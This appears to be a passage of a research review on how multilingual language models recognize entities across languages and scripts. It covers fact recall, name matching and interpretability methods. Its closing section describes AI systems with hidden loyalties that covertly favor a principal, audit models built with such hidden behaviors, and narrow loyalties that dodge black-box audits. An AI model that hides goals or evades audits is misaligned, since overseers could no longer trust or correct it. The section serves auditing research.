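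On current evidence, the most likely of the three possibilities for common words seems to be that concepts lean toward English in models trained mostly on English. Sharing probably doesn't require this lean. The evidence for names is much thinner. Of these experiments, only Schut and colleagues' test on capitals was designed around proper names, and it used four European languages with similar spellings. Wendler and colleagues used mostly nouns such as "flower", Körner and colleagues used only nouns such as "mill", and Tezuka and Inoue took their states from the ends of whole questions.

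Names may not behave like these nouns. A model can turn "United States" into "États-Unis" by translating the two words, without representing which country they refer to. Translating "美国" word by word doesn't produce "États-Unis", so "美国" is a good name to test.

Concept patching would need little change to test country names. A researcher could average the states for "美国" and Russian "США" over prompts that translate them into several languages, then copy the average into an Estonian-to-French prompt that ends with "Kanada". The model should write "États-Unis". The same procedure with the Chinese and Russian names for Mexico should produce "Mexique". If both averages made the model name the same country, they would carry little more than the idea of a North American country.

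## Recalling facts about one entity in different languages

A model may connect "フランス", the Japanese name for France, with "France" and still get the country's capital right in English but wrong in Japanese. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) tested models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages. Models could often recall a fact in one language but not in another. For *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) wrote four-option multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. Qwen2.5-7B answered 54% correctly in nine languages with plenty of available text and 42% in the other three, but got only about 5% of the facts right in every one of the twelve.

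### From question to answer

The question "フランスの首都はどこにありますか?" asks where France's capital is. To answer it, a model has to:

1. identify France from "フランス"
2. recognize that the question asks for a capital, and retrieve Paris
3. write the answer in Japanese, as "パリ"

The model may not recognize the name, or may confuse it with a similar one. It may recognize France but fail to retrieve the capital. Or it may retrieve the capital but write the wrong word. In *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), Wang, Adel and colleagues asked Llama-2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. "Ottawa" appeared in the middle layers, but the model wrote "多伦多" (Toronto).

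Researchers can't tell from a wrong answer alone which step failed, so they examine the middle layers, or repair one step and see whether the answer improves.

### What languages share when recall succeeds

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find out which parts of recall depend on the language. They tested three multilingual models, XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, on English and ten other languages. They took the hidden state at the last token of an English prompt, where the model predicts the answer, and copied it to the end of another prompt. They repeated this at every layer. The paper's examples show how to interpret the results:

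| State copied from | Into | Model writes | What the state contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin" | The relation (capital), but not the answer |
| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | "París" | The relation, but not the output language |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is) | "Berlin", not Spanish "Berlín" | The relation and the output language, but not the answer |

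In XGLM and EuroLLM, the last token received the relation first, then the output language, then the answer. In mT5, which processes the whole prompt in a separate network before it writes anything, the relation and the language arrived at about the same time.

The Spanish example about Germany is the most relevant to names. A state from an English question about France could extract "Berlin" from the Spanish name "Alemania", so the model must have represented the Spanish name in a form that also works with an English question. Fierro and colleagues conclude that models represent the subject (the entity the question is about) and the relation in much the same way across languages, but that extracting the answer depends on the output language.

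However, the researchers used only facts that the model had answered correctly. The results therefore describe successful recall and can't show how often a model fails to connect two names. XGLM got only 6 facts right in Japanese and EuroLLM 42, so the researchers left Japanese out for both models. Only the mT5 results cover it.

### Where recall breaks down

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined failures as well. Their 2,862 test items are 477 facts in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The facts cover ten relations, such as a country's currency or a musician's instrument. Llama-3.2-3B answered 21.3% correctly. The logit lens divided the errors into two groups:

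- In 21.7% of them, the right answer in English ranked first around layer 21, but the right word in the question's language never did.
- In the other 78.3%, the right answer did not rank first in either language.

The model could translate better than the first group suggests. When asked directly to translate the answers from English, it got 56% right. To make the model use this ability, the researchers steered it much as Schut and colleagues did. They subtracted its average state for factual questions from its average state for translation prompts, then added the difference to the last token's state at layer 21. Among questions where the right English answer had appeared, this raised the share of right final answers from 40% to 68%.

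For the errors where no English answer appeared, the researchers averaged the model's states for prompts that included five sample questions and answers. Adding this average vector at layer 3 made the right English answer appear more often. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and by 37.6 points in the language where the model had done worst. They worked better than having the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back, but not as well as putting five sample questions and answers in the prompt.

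Some of the 78.3% are failures for reasons other than not recognizing a name. The model doesn't know some of the facts in any language, and the logit lens can miss an answer that the model holds in another form. The model may also not have understood what kind of answer to give. The vector from the sample questions helped even though it was the same for every fact and so couldn't have identified the entity in a question.

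Wang and colleagues instead identify the final switch into the output language as the main point of failure. They studied facts that Llama-2-7B and BLOOM-560M got right in English but wrong in another language. This excludes facts that a model never learned, so failures in the last layers make up a larger share of the errors that remain. A shortcut that bypassed those layers improved accuracy and consistency, which supports their explanation for at least some of these errors.

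### Testing whether a model can translate the names

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the role of names more directly in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*. They evaluated 12 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on KLAR, Wang and colleagues' dataset of 2,619 facts in 17 languages.

In one task, the model translated the names of each fact's subject and answer. A typical prompt gives the Japanese and English names of France, Serbia and Italy, followed by "イギリス", and the model should write "United Kingdom". The alignment score for two languages is the translation accuracy averaged over both directions.

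In the other task, the model answered a question about the fact in each language, after three sample questions. Consistency is the number of facts a model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one, the same overlap measure that Lindsey and colleagues used for features. Giving the same wrong answer in both languages doesn't count as consistent.

Across the 136 pairs of languages, consistency correlated with alignment of the subjects' names at more than 0.7 in every model, and with alignment of the answers' names at more than 0.5. Part of this correlation is probably due to how much text a model saw in each language, since more text should improve both translation and recall. The scoring could also create a correlation, because both tasks require the model's output to contain the same expected name for the answer, and an unusual expected name would lower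 both scores.

The researchers called an individual fact aligned if the model correctly translated the subject's name or the answer's in at least one direction. Llama-3.1-8B had 99% of facts aligned but got only 60% right in both languages. When models failed to translate either name in either direction, they got the fact right in both languages less than 10% of the time.

Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment is nearly necessary for consistent recall but not sufficient. Complete failures of alignment can explain only about 1% of the cases in which Gemma 3 12B did not get a fact right in both languages, but more than 40% for OLMo 2 1B, a small model trained mainly on English. These shares may be too low, because a model that can translate "Paris" passes the alignment test even if it doesn't recognize the subject's name.

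### Giving the model the English name

The same study tested two fixes. One replaces the subject with its English name, as in "Franceの首都は…". The other adds the English name in parentheses, as in "フランス (France) の首都は…". The table shows average accuracy and consistency for half the models.

| | Accuracy: original | Name replaced | Name added | Consistency: original | Name replaced | Name added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
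| Gemma 3 1B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Adding the name worked better than substituting it for the original name in all 12 models, perhaps because the model could still use the original. The largest gains were in OLMo 2 13B, which presumably stores many facts in English that it can't retrieve through foreign names. Gains were also larger for questions in non-Latin scripts than for others.

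However, most errors remained. Adding the English name reduced the number of errors by about 11% in Gemma 3 12B and 24% in OLMo 2 13B, counting any new errors it caused. Across all 12 models, the reduction ranged from 4% to 24%.

Recognizing the entity may explain only part of these gains. An English name may also steer the model toward English in general, or give away the answer, as "Byelorussian Soviet Socialist Republic" does when the question asks for an official language. Adding the French or Spanish name instead would help show how much of the effect is specific to English.

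### Sentences that mix two languages

Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced only the subject, "Paris", with its name in one of 52 other languages. They compared the model's top five predictions with those for the fully English sentence. They also removed the subject altogether, to see how much the predictions agreed without it.

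Models were less consistent when the name came from a language unlike English. A difference in script had the largest effect in the Llama 3 models and in XLM-R, an older model that reads text in both directions. Models that process the input in a separate network, like mT5, were less affected. In the layer-by-layer results, scores for Arabic and Tamil names were often close to those with no subject, which suggests that the model sometimes got very little information about the entity from these names.

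But the test can also penalize a model that recognizes the name. If an Arabic name makes the model predict the right country in Arabic, its predictions no longer match the English ones. Accepting the answer in either language would avoid this.

Training on sentences that mix languages, or on matching words across languages, improved consistency most, especially for non-Latin scripts. General training to follow instructions had little effect. A version of XLM-R with more than three times the vocabulary was only slightly more consistent, so keeping more names as single tokens doesn't solve the problem by itself.

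Mixing more English into a question can greatly improve recall. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) extended KLAR by translating its questions into 18 Indian languages, creating *IndicKLAR*. For 11 of these languages, they also wrote mixed versions that keep the Indian language's grammar but use English content words, as many speakers do. Across nine models, accuracy on the fully translated questions was up to 50 percentage points lower than in English, while accuracy on the mixed versions was within about 5 points of English.

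These versions change words for the relation as well as the subject's name, so recognition of the entity can't explain all of the improvement. They may also make the last step easier if they let the model answer in English. Writing the questions in Latin letters without translating them helped much less, with scores 10 to 20 points below those of the mixed versions, so the English words mattered more than the Latin script.

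The researchers also told models to translate the question silently and give only the answer. In Telugu, this gave an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.64 for adding the subject's English name. The instruction may have worked better because it applies to the whole question.

### Awkward questions and unusual names

Some of the measured inconsistency comes from the tests. MLAMA, the dataset that Ai and colleagues used, covers 53 languages. Its creators translated sentence templates such as "[X] was born in [Y]" separately from the names that fill them. The Russian template puts "was born" in the masculine even when the subject is a woman, such as the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. A Czech template translates "capital" as "kapitál", which means financial capital, not a capital city.

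*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* compares these sentences with whole-sentence translations by Google Translate. Llama-2-7B had to rank the right answer above as many as 50 wrong ones. With the whole-sentence translations, its accuracy rose from 58% to 67% in Czech and from 55% to 79% in Indonesian, but didn't change in Spanish. On Czech questions asking for a given country's capital, accuracy rose from 52% to 89%. A researcher who used the original questions might have concluded that the model didn't know these capitals in Czech.

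Better grammar explains only part of the gain. Google Translate sometimes added what kind of thing a name refers to, which helps with a film title such as "The Pianist". In Chinese, it often kept a name in Latin letters or put the Latin spelling in parentheses after the Chinese one, much like Liu and colleagues' repair. When ChatGPT translated the sentences while the names stayed fixed, accuracy rose by only 3 to 4 points in Russian and Czech and fell by 5 points in Croatian. Fluent wording alone therefore seems to help less than the Google results suggest.

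Correct answers can also be marked wrong because they use a different form or name from the one listed. Russian changes the ending of "Stockholm" after "was born in", but MLAMA accepts only the dictionary form. If the listed answer in a Japanese test is "アメリカ合衆国" (United States of America), a model that writes the everyday name "アメリカ" gets no credit. Accepting other names for the answers raised scores in every language tested.

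Lenient scoring can have the opposite effect. When Wang and colleagues asked BLOOM-560M in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is in, it wrote "南美洲" (South America). The right answer, "南极洲" (Antarctica), starts with the same token, so a test that checked only the first token would have counted the mistake as correct.

Word order is a further problem in Japanese, where a sentence that states a fact usually puts the verb last, after the answer. If a researcher cuts the sentence off just before the answer, the prompt may not show what the question is about. KLAR avoids this by using prompts that contain a full question and end with "The answer is:".

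### How much comes from not recognizing the entity

For well-known entities and models trained on many languages, failure to recognize the subject's name probably causes a minority of the errors. This failure seems to matter more in models trained mainly on English and when the name is in a different script.

*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested larger models with questions about local knowledge that probably occurs in only one or a few languages in the training text. Accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question and the knowledge shared a script, after accounting for the model, the source language and how well the model reads the question's language. Also sharing a language or a language family made no significant further difference.

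The models in this study write out their reasoning before they answer. For three of them, the researchers started this reasoning with the name of the question's key entity in its original language. Compared with the same opening without the name, accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they matched. The name narrowed the gap between these two kinds of question by 38% in Qwen3-235B (from 6.6 points to 4.1), 20% in GPT-OSS-120B and 13% in GLM-4.5-Air. A model may still fail to use a name it is given, so these figures don't measure recognition errors exactly.

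Random variation in the answers may explain another part of the inconsistency. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) combined several responses to reduce this variation, which improved transfer between languages by up to 12 points. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) also reports unstable answers across languages in four models, including Llama 4 Maverick. A model that gets a fact right on some attempts hasn't simply failed to learn it, but the variation could arise at any step, including recognition of the name.

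Training can also improve access to facts that a model already has. Von Rad and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers in 12 languages, with a bonus when all 12 were right. Its accuracy on the KLAR test rose by 9 points in the languages used in training and by 8 points in others. They had removed facts from the test that also appeared in the training data, so the model can't have learned these answers from the training. Further training on translated texts alone lowered accuracy by 9 and 12 points, respectively.

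In other cases, the model never connects the fact with the second language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed selected facts from Persian training text and tested whether a model could still recall them in Persian after learning them in English. Only a small fraction transferred, mostly facts about subjects that were common in the English text. Recall for rarer subjects was close to chance. Better output in the last layers could not have solved this, but the model may have failed either to recognize the Persian name or to retrieve the fact.

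To separate the steps, a researcher could start with facts that a model gets right in English and change one part of the question at a time. Replacing only "France" with "フランス", and accepting either "Paris" or "パリ", would test whether the model recognizes the name. Translating the rest of the question would then test whether it understands the relation in Japanese, and accepting only "パリ" would test whether it can give the answer in Japanese. The drop in accuracy at each stage would show roughly how many errors that step causes.

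## The same name written in different scripts

When a model fails a question about "フランス" (France), the cause may be the name, the question or the answer. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, isolated the effect of the name. They asked models whether two names belong to the same person, and changed only the script of the names, not the people or the wording. The models didn't have to translate anything or produce a name.

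### Two names, one question

The test uses 601 pairs from Wikidata. Each pairs a person's usual name with an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname, and both names exist in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. Each matching pair has a non-matching counterpart, nearly always with someone of the same occupation, such as Reese Witherspoon for Lady Gaga.

The questions were in Marathi, Hindi or English, with three wordings each. Every question appeared twice, once with A meaning "yes" and once with B, so a model that always picked A would get half right. The researchers read the answer from the model's scores for the two letters:

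margin = score for "yes" − score for "no"

A positive margin counts as "yes". With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari. It rejected more than 99% of the non-matching pairs in both scripts. In Devanagari, it accepted matching pairs only slightly more often for names of Indian origin than for foreign names (9.4% and 8.3%), although Indian names should be more common in Devanagari text.

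The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the English questions:

| | Devanagari, matching | Devanagari, non-matching | Latin, matching | Latin, non-matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 100 | 56 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 97 | 22 | 98 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 85 | 68 | 94 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 28 | 100 | 68 | 99 |
| Sarvam-M-24B | 83 | 97 | 88 | 97 |

Gemma leans toward "yes", so Devanagari lowers its accuracy mainly on non-matching pairs, and a test with only matching pairs would show little effect of script. Sarvam-M, a relative of Mistral-Small adapted to Indian languages, has the second-smallest gap between scripts on matching pairs, after Gemma. The adaptation may be the reason, but the two models come from different versions of Mistral-Small. With Marathi questions, Sarvam-M also leaned toward "yes" and wrongly accepted about a third of the non-matching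 pairs in Devanagari. Llama often gave the same letter whatever the Marathi question was, so its Marathi results don't measure recognition.

A second set covers 374 of the same people in Malayalam, which has its own script and belongs to a different language family. When asked in Malayalam, Qwen accepted 48.8% of matching pairs in Latin letters but 5.3% in Malayalam script. Software transliterated about three quarters of the Malayalam names, and a speaker then checked them. Some of these spellings may be rare in ordinary text, which would make the Malayalam test harder for reasons other than the script.

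### When good ranking leads to wrong answers

An acceptance rate of 8.5% suggests that Qwen can barely match names in Devanagari. But a yes-or-no answer depends only on whether the margin is above zero. Suppose that a model gave these margins to four matching and four non-matching pairs:

| | Margins | Answers of "yes" | Margins plus 3.5 | Answers of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | −1, −2, −3, −5 | 0 of 4 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 3 of 4 |
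| Non-matching | −4, −6, −7, −8 | 0 of 4 | −0.5, −2.5, −3.5, −4.5 | 0 of 4 |

The model initially answers "no" to every pair, so its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs) is 50%, the same as guessing. But it ranks the pairs well. The matching pair has the higher margin in 15 of the 16 possible comparisons between a matching pair and a non-matching one. This share, 0.94, is called the AUROC, and chance is 0.5. Adding 3.5 to every margin raises balanced accuracy to 87.5% and leaves the AUROC unchanged. The matching pair at −5 is still wrong, and a constant large enough to fix it would also make the model accept the non-matching pair at −4. So a misplaced threshold caused three of the four original errors, and the fourth occurred because the model failed to tell a matching pair from a non-matching one.

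Most of Qwen's errors come from a misplaced threshold. Gopal and colleagues chose a single constant using a separate set of pairs, then added it to Qwen's margins for 120 new pairs in Devanagari. This raised balanced accuracy on the Marathi questions from 0.525 to 0.879. The share of matching pairs Qwen accepted rose from 6% to 81%, and the share of non-matching pairs it accepted rose from 1% to 5%.

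They also trained a probe on Qwen's hidden states, using only names in Latin letters, and tested it on names in Devanagari. At the last token of the second name, the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.933. The constant therefore closes 87% of the gap in balanced accuracy between Qwen's own answers and the probe. Most of the information the probe finds reaches the model's output score but rarely raises that score above zero.

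The threshold is also poorly placed for names in Latin letters, where Qwen rejected about two thirds of the matching pairs with Marathi questions. Devanagari lowers the margins further. It also makes the ranking somewhat worse, which moving the threshold cannot fix. With Marathi questions, the AUROC is 0.037 lower in Devanagari than in Latin letters. In the Malayalam test, it fell from 0.990 to 0.925.

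The acceptance rate alone can mislead, as the results for mixed scripts show. With English questions, Qwen accepted 66% of matching pairs when the first name was in Latin letters and the second in Devanagari, and 56% when both were in Latin letters. Its ranking was no better with mixed scripts, so it was only answering "yes" more readily.

### How much is only spelling

Many aliases are longer or shorter versions of the same name, so the two strings often look alike. A simple classifier trained on five measures of similarity between the Devanagari strings, such as how many characters they share, also reached 0.933 without using Qwen's hidden states. The probe's score therefore doesn't show that Qwen represents who the people are.

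They then chose non-matching names that looked more like the true ones and retrained both classifiers. The string classifier fell to 0.796, while a probe at the question mark fell from 0.925 to 0.908. So the hidden states contain something useful beyond those five measures, which could be the person's identity, a subtler spelling pattern, or how familiar the names are. The control was only partly successful, because just 25 of the 120 test pairs had a closely matched alternative. An unrelated person rarely has a name as similar to "George Eliot" as "Eliot, George" is.

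The evidence for hidden knowledge is weak for pairs with little spelling in common, which are the most informative. Of the 120 matching pairs, 18 had a string similarity of 0.5 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe got 39% of these right, and the string classifier got 22%.

Another result from the same study suggests that script affects ranking more when the two names aren't spelled alike. On 144 pairs whose names were mostly dissimilar, Qwen's AUROC was about 0.75 in Devanagari and 0.90 in Latin letters. For such names, the idea that the model has the information but doesn't output it is at best part of the explanation. A pair like "Subhas Chandra Bose" and "Netaji" tests knowledge of an alias much better than two spellings of one surname do.

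### The second name in the middle layers

To find where script affects the answer, Gopal and colleagues used activation patching. They took pairs that Qwen matched correctly when at least one name was in Latin letters but rejected when both were in Devanagari, then copied states from the successful run into the failed one. Averaged over layers 10 to 18 of 28, the effect on the margin was:

| State copied at | Marathi questions | Hindi questions | English questions |
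|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Second name | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Question mark | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The model can't compare the two names until it reaches the second. Only the second position mattered, whichever name came first. The effect was largest around layers 16 and 17 and had mostly disappeared by layer 18, when information had moved to later tokens.

Changing a single layer rarely turned a "no" into a "yes". Copying the states at both names and the question mark in all of layers 12 to 17 did so for 50% of the Marathi pairs, 60% of the Hindi pairs and 71% of the English pairs, and the model still rejected every non-matching pair. The samples were small, with only 12 Marathi, 15 Hindi and 24 English pairs.

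The controls limit what can be concluded about identity. With Marathi questions, a state from the right person's names worked better than one from someone else's. With Hindi and English questions, the difference was too uncertain to tell which worked better, though in Hindi the wrong person's state did slightly better on average. The copied state may partly carry a general signal that two names match, whoever they belong to. The researchers also invented 600 people by recombining parts of real names, so there was no real person for the model to recognize. Copying states at the second name still had the largest effect of the three positions in the table, at about a third of the usual strength.

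Changing the state at the same position can improve the answers. The researchers used other people's names to compute the average change in the second name's state when either name switches to Latin letters, and added that change in layers 12 to 17. Qwen then accepted 33.5% of matching Devanagari pairs with Marathi questions, up from 6.5%, and still rejected 98.5% of non-matching ones. But adding a constant to the margin raised acceptance almost as much, to 31.2%, so the gain came mostly from moving the threshold. Adding the same change to the state also raised acceptance in Latin letters, from 34.0% to 62.9%, so the gap between the scripts remained.

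These details all concern Qwen. In Mistral-Small, the second name again mattered more than the first, but the effect was about a tenth as large and peaked in relatively earlier layers. In Gemma, the question mark mattered more than either name when the question was in Marathi.

### Fewer tokens are not enough

Devanagari names take many more tokens, which gives a model more pieces to combine into a name. If that were the main problem, romanization, which rewrites a name in Latin letters, should help. Gopal and colleagues tried five automatic methods. The balanced accuracies here are Qwen's on held-out pairs:

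| | Average tokens per name | Marathi questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | 16.5 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Automatic romanization | 7.7–10.4 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Usual Latin spelling | 5.7 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Romanization shortened the names, but it didn't improve the Marathi results and made the English results worse. The likely reason is that the software produced the usual Latin spelling for fewer than 5% of names. It turned George Eliot into "jorja iliyata" and Indira Gandhi into "imdira gamdhi". A model has probably seen "Indira Gandhi" thousands of times but almost never "imdira gamdhi".

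The test changes spelling and length together, so it can't rule out that long token sequences hurt performance. Names that break into relatively more tokens in Devanagari benefited slightly more from Latin letters (a correlation of 0.15). But Gemma and Llama split Devanagari names into only 9 or 10 tokens on average, and their results still depended on script. Testing correct but unfamiliar Latin spellings would help separate the effects of spelling and length.

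Adding the usual Latin spelling in brackets after both Devanagari names worked better. Qwen's acceptance of matching pairs rose from 6.5% to 21.9% with Marathi questions and from 28.3% to 61.3% with English ones. Liu and colleagues got a similar gain on factual questions by adding an English name. Adding the usual spelling requires already knowing it, though, and automatic romanization in the brackets helped much less.

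### Latin letters inside the model

Models also seem to use romanization internally when they write. *RomanLens* (2025), which reported this first, applied the logit lens and found, in six of seven languages, romanized pieces of words in the last layers before the model wrote them in another script. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) found the same in *The Latin Substrate* when models converted words from one script to another. As Llama-2-13B turned the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, pieces such as "ka" and "adu" appeared in the middle and upper layers.

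This is consistent with the failure of romanized input. A model can pass through Latin letters when it spells out a word and still fail to recognize "jorja iliyata" when it reads it. The logit lens may also exaggerate the role of Latin letters, because many tokenizers have a whole token for each Latin letter but split letters in other scripts into fragments.

The choice of output script seems to depend on a small part of the model. Gurgurov and colleagues found five attention heads, mostly in late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that could switch it from romanized Hindi to Devanagari. Replacing the heads' activity throughout a reply changed the script for all 70 test prompts. The reverse switch worked 77% of the time. They also found that the model's states for the same sentence in two scripts grew less similar in later layers. Researchers comparing names near the output could therefore mistake a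 difference in script for a difference in entity. Gurgurov and colleagues tested words and whole sentences, but not names.

Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and software can convert one to the other without losing anything. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) used this to compare sparse-autoencoder features. Gurgurov and colleagues report that the same sentence activated largely overlapping features in the two scripts. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a result that seems to conflict with this, in which romanizing a language that normally uses another script activated a mostly different set of features associated with that language. Both results can be true, because training data includes plenty of Serbian in each script, and because features that track a language may change while those for the content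 stay the same.

### A different name is not a different script

An early version of the Devanagari test contained an error that anyone building such a test could make. Wikidata keeps a separate list of aliases for each language and doesn't record which entries correspond. The researchers had picked a Marathi alias and an English alias independently, so some items had different names in the two scripts:

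| In Devanagari | In Latin letters |
|---|---|
| Kepler Laveran Lima Ferreira | Pepe |
| George Herman Ruth | Babe Ruth |
| Rama IX, Thailand | Bhumibol Adulyadej |

Changing the script of these items also changed the question. In all ten published examples, the name in Latin letters was the more familiar one, so the error would have exaggerated the script gap. Gopal and colleagues rebuilt the set by choosing the two forms together and checking every item by hand. Automatic checks would not have been enough, because the procedure that flagged the ten bad items also flagged seven good ones with odd-looking transliterations. Rebuilding the set could not make the two spellings equally familiar, so the remaining gap is not purely an effect of script.

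*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes an error with a similar lesson, which is that a baseline that should be perfect is a useful check on the test itself. The study tested whether models could review possible matches between bank customers and people on sanctions lists without missing many more of the listed people than a simple rule based on birth dates. All three models passed, but the rule missed 1.8% of the listed people when it should have missed nobody. The cause was 21 artificial customers whose birth dates differed more from the list than intended. Without them, the rule missed nobody, while the models missed 1.6% to 2.2% and all failed.

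### Matching people and organizations from records

Two spellings of a name can fail to match even when they share a script. In Huyut's test of sanctions screening, software that compares spellings found every listed person when given the exact name, but only 69% when given Turkish spellings of Arabic names, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". Adding a language model's numerical representations of names raised this to 74%.

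An identical name does not guarantee the same person either. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, tested names from historical sources on the Mongol world, where two different people are both called "Oghul Qaimish". Five models each judged five such pairs. They got none of the 25 judgments right with only the names, but with descriptions from the sources they got 24 right and declined to answer once. Qwen3-8B correctly separated ten pairs when given only the descriptions, but wrongly merged them when given the names as well. Making Qwen more likely to answer "yes" for Devanagari names would make mistakes like these more likely.

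The best evidence on organizations comes from *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026), a set of 755,540 pairs of records, about 23% of which concern companies or other organizations. GPT-4o judged 98.4% of a sample correctly. The researchers report that language models' errors were concentrated in names written in different scripts and in small discrepancies, such as a date off by one day.

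A model can score well overall despite poor results on other scripts, because only 3.8% of the pairs have one name in Latin letters and the other in a different script. If all of GPT-4o's errors were on those pairs, it would have got about 42% of them wrong. Even if every error involved an organization, GPT-4o would still have matched about 93% of the organizations correctly.

But these records often include dates, addresses or identification numbers, so a model may not need to recognize the name. The standard prompt also told models to treat two records as a match unless they found a contradiction, which should counteract a tendency like Qwen's to answer "no". The results therefore don't show whether a model would connect an organization's names in two scripts without the extra details and that instruction.

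### What a test of states would need

None of these studies reports how script affects country names. Country names may be easier than the names in the Devanagari test because they are short and very common. They may also be harder to compare fairly across scripts, because languages often translate them. The Hindi "संयुक्त राज्य" means "united states", so comparing it with "United States" would change both the name and the script. "अमेरिका" for "America" and "यूएसए" for "USA" would be better because they keep the sound of the Latin-script forms.

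A researcher could ask a model whether "अमेरिका" and "यूएसए" name the same country, then ask the same about "America" and "USA". The non-matching pairs should include similar countries, such as Canada, and the results should report both the AUROC and the share of "yes" answers. The same test would work for organizations, with "नाटो" and "NATO" each paired with the full name in the same script. Serbian would remove most doubt about whether the name itself had changed, since the Cyrillic "Америка" and the Latin "Amerika" correspond letter for letter.

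## Following one entity through a model in practice

One practical reason to follow an entity across its names and scripts is to audit models for hidden favoritism. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, discusses models that advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. This actor, which the paper calls the principal, could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Loyalty to one principal gives auditors something definite to look for, but they have to recognize the principal under every name it goes by.

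### What audits have tested so far

One test in the paper's research agenda is whether a model gives an entity special weight in its decisions compared with similar entities. An auditor might ask the model for advice on a trade dispute involving the United States, then replace the United States with Canada and see whether the advice changes. This checks whether the model's representation of the United States affects decisions that shouldn't depend on it. A strong representation alone would prove little, because any capable model encodes a lot of information about the country.

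The paper also mentions a deployed model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was xAI's Grok 4, which was found in July 2025 to be checking what Elon Musk had said. xAI called the behavior unintended.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared audit tools on 56 models with hidden behaviors, four models for each of 14 behaviors. One behavior is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many different texts, raised this to 58%.

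Sparse autoencoders helped little, and the researchers' way of selecting features may have worked especially poorly for entities. They recorded features on 50 general prompts and started from the 50 most active features at each token. An entity's feature can rank below the top 50 and still matter, as Templeton and colleagues' California feature did.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) compared a model's behavior toward its principal, a politician, with its behavior toward other politicians, who served as matched controls. Neither study appears to have varied the principal's name or the language of the conversation. With the models that favor Russia, an auditor could also have tried "Moscow", "the Russian Federation" and "Россия". It is unknown whether the preference would have been as easy to find under those names.

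Auditors also have a growing reason to look inside models instead of relying on the models' written output. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model weighs a country's interests without mentioning the country, auditors may learn nothing about this from its output. But a probe, a feature or a written description of a hidden state can miss an entity that appears under another name, or mistake a different entity for it.

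### A probe that learned one name

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognize the United States. All the positive examples contain "the United States", and the negative ones contain "Canada". The probe can succeed by detecting the country, the words "United States" or a mixture of the two, and nothing in this training favors detecting the country.

For an invented example, let a hidden state have just two numbers. The first measures how strongly the model represents the country, and the second how closely the name resembles "United States". The probe adds them and reports the country if the total is above 1:

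| Name | Country | Spelling | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the United States | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Detected |
| Canada | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Correctly ignored |
| 美国 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | Missed |
| United Mexican States | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | False alarm |

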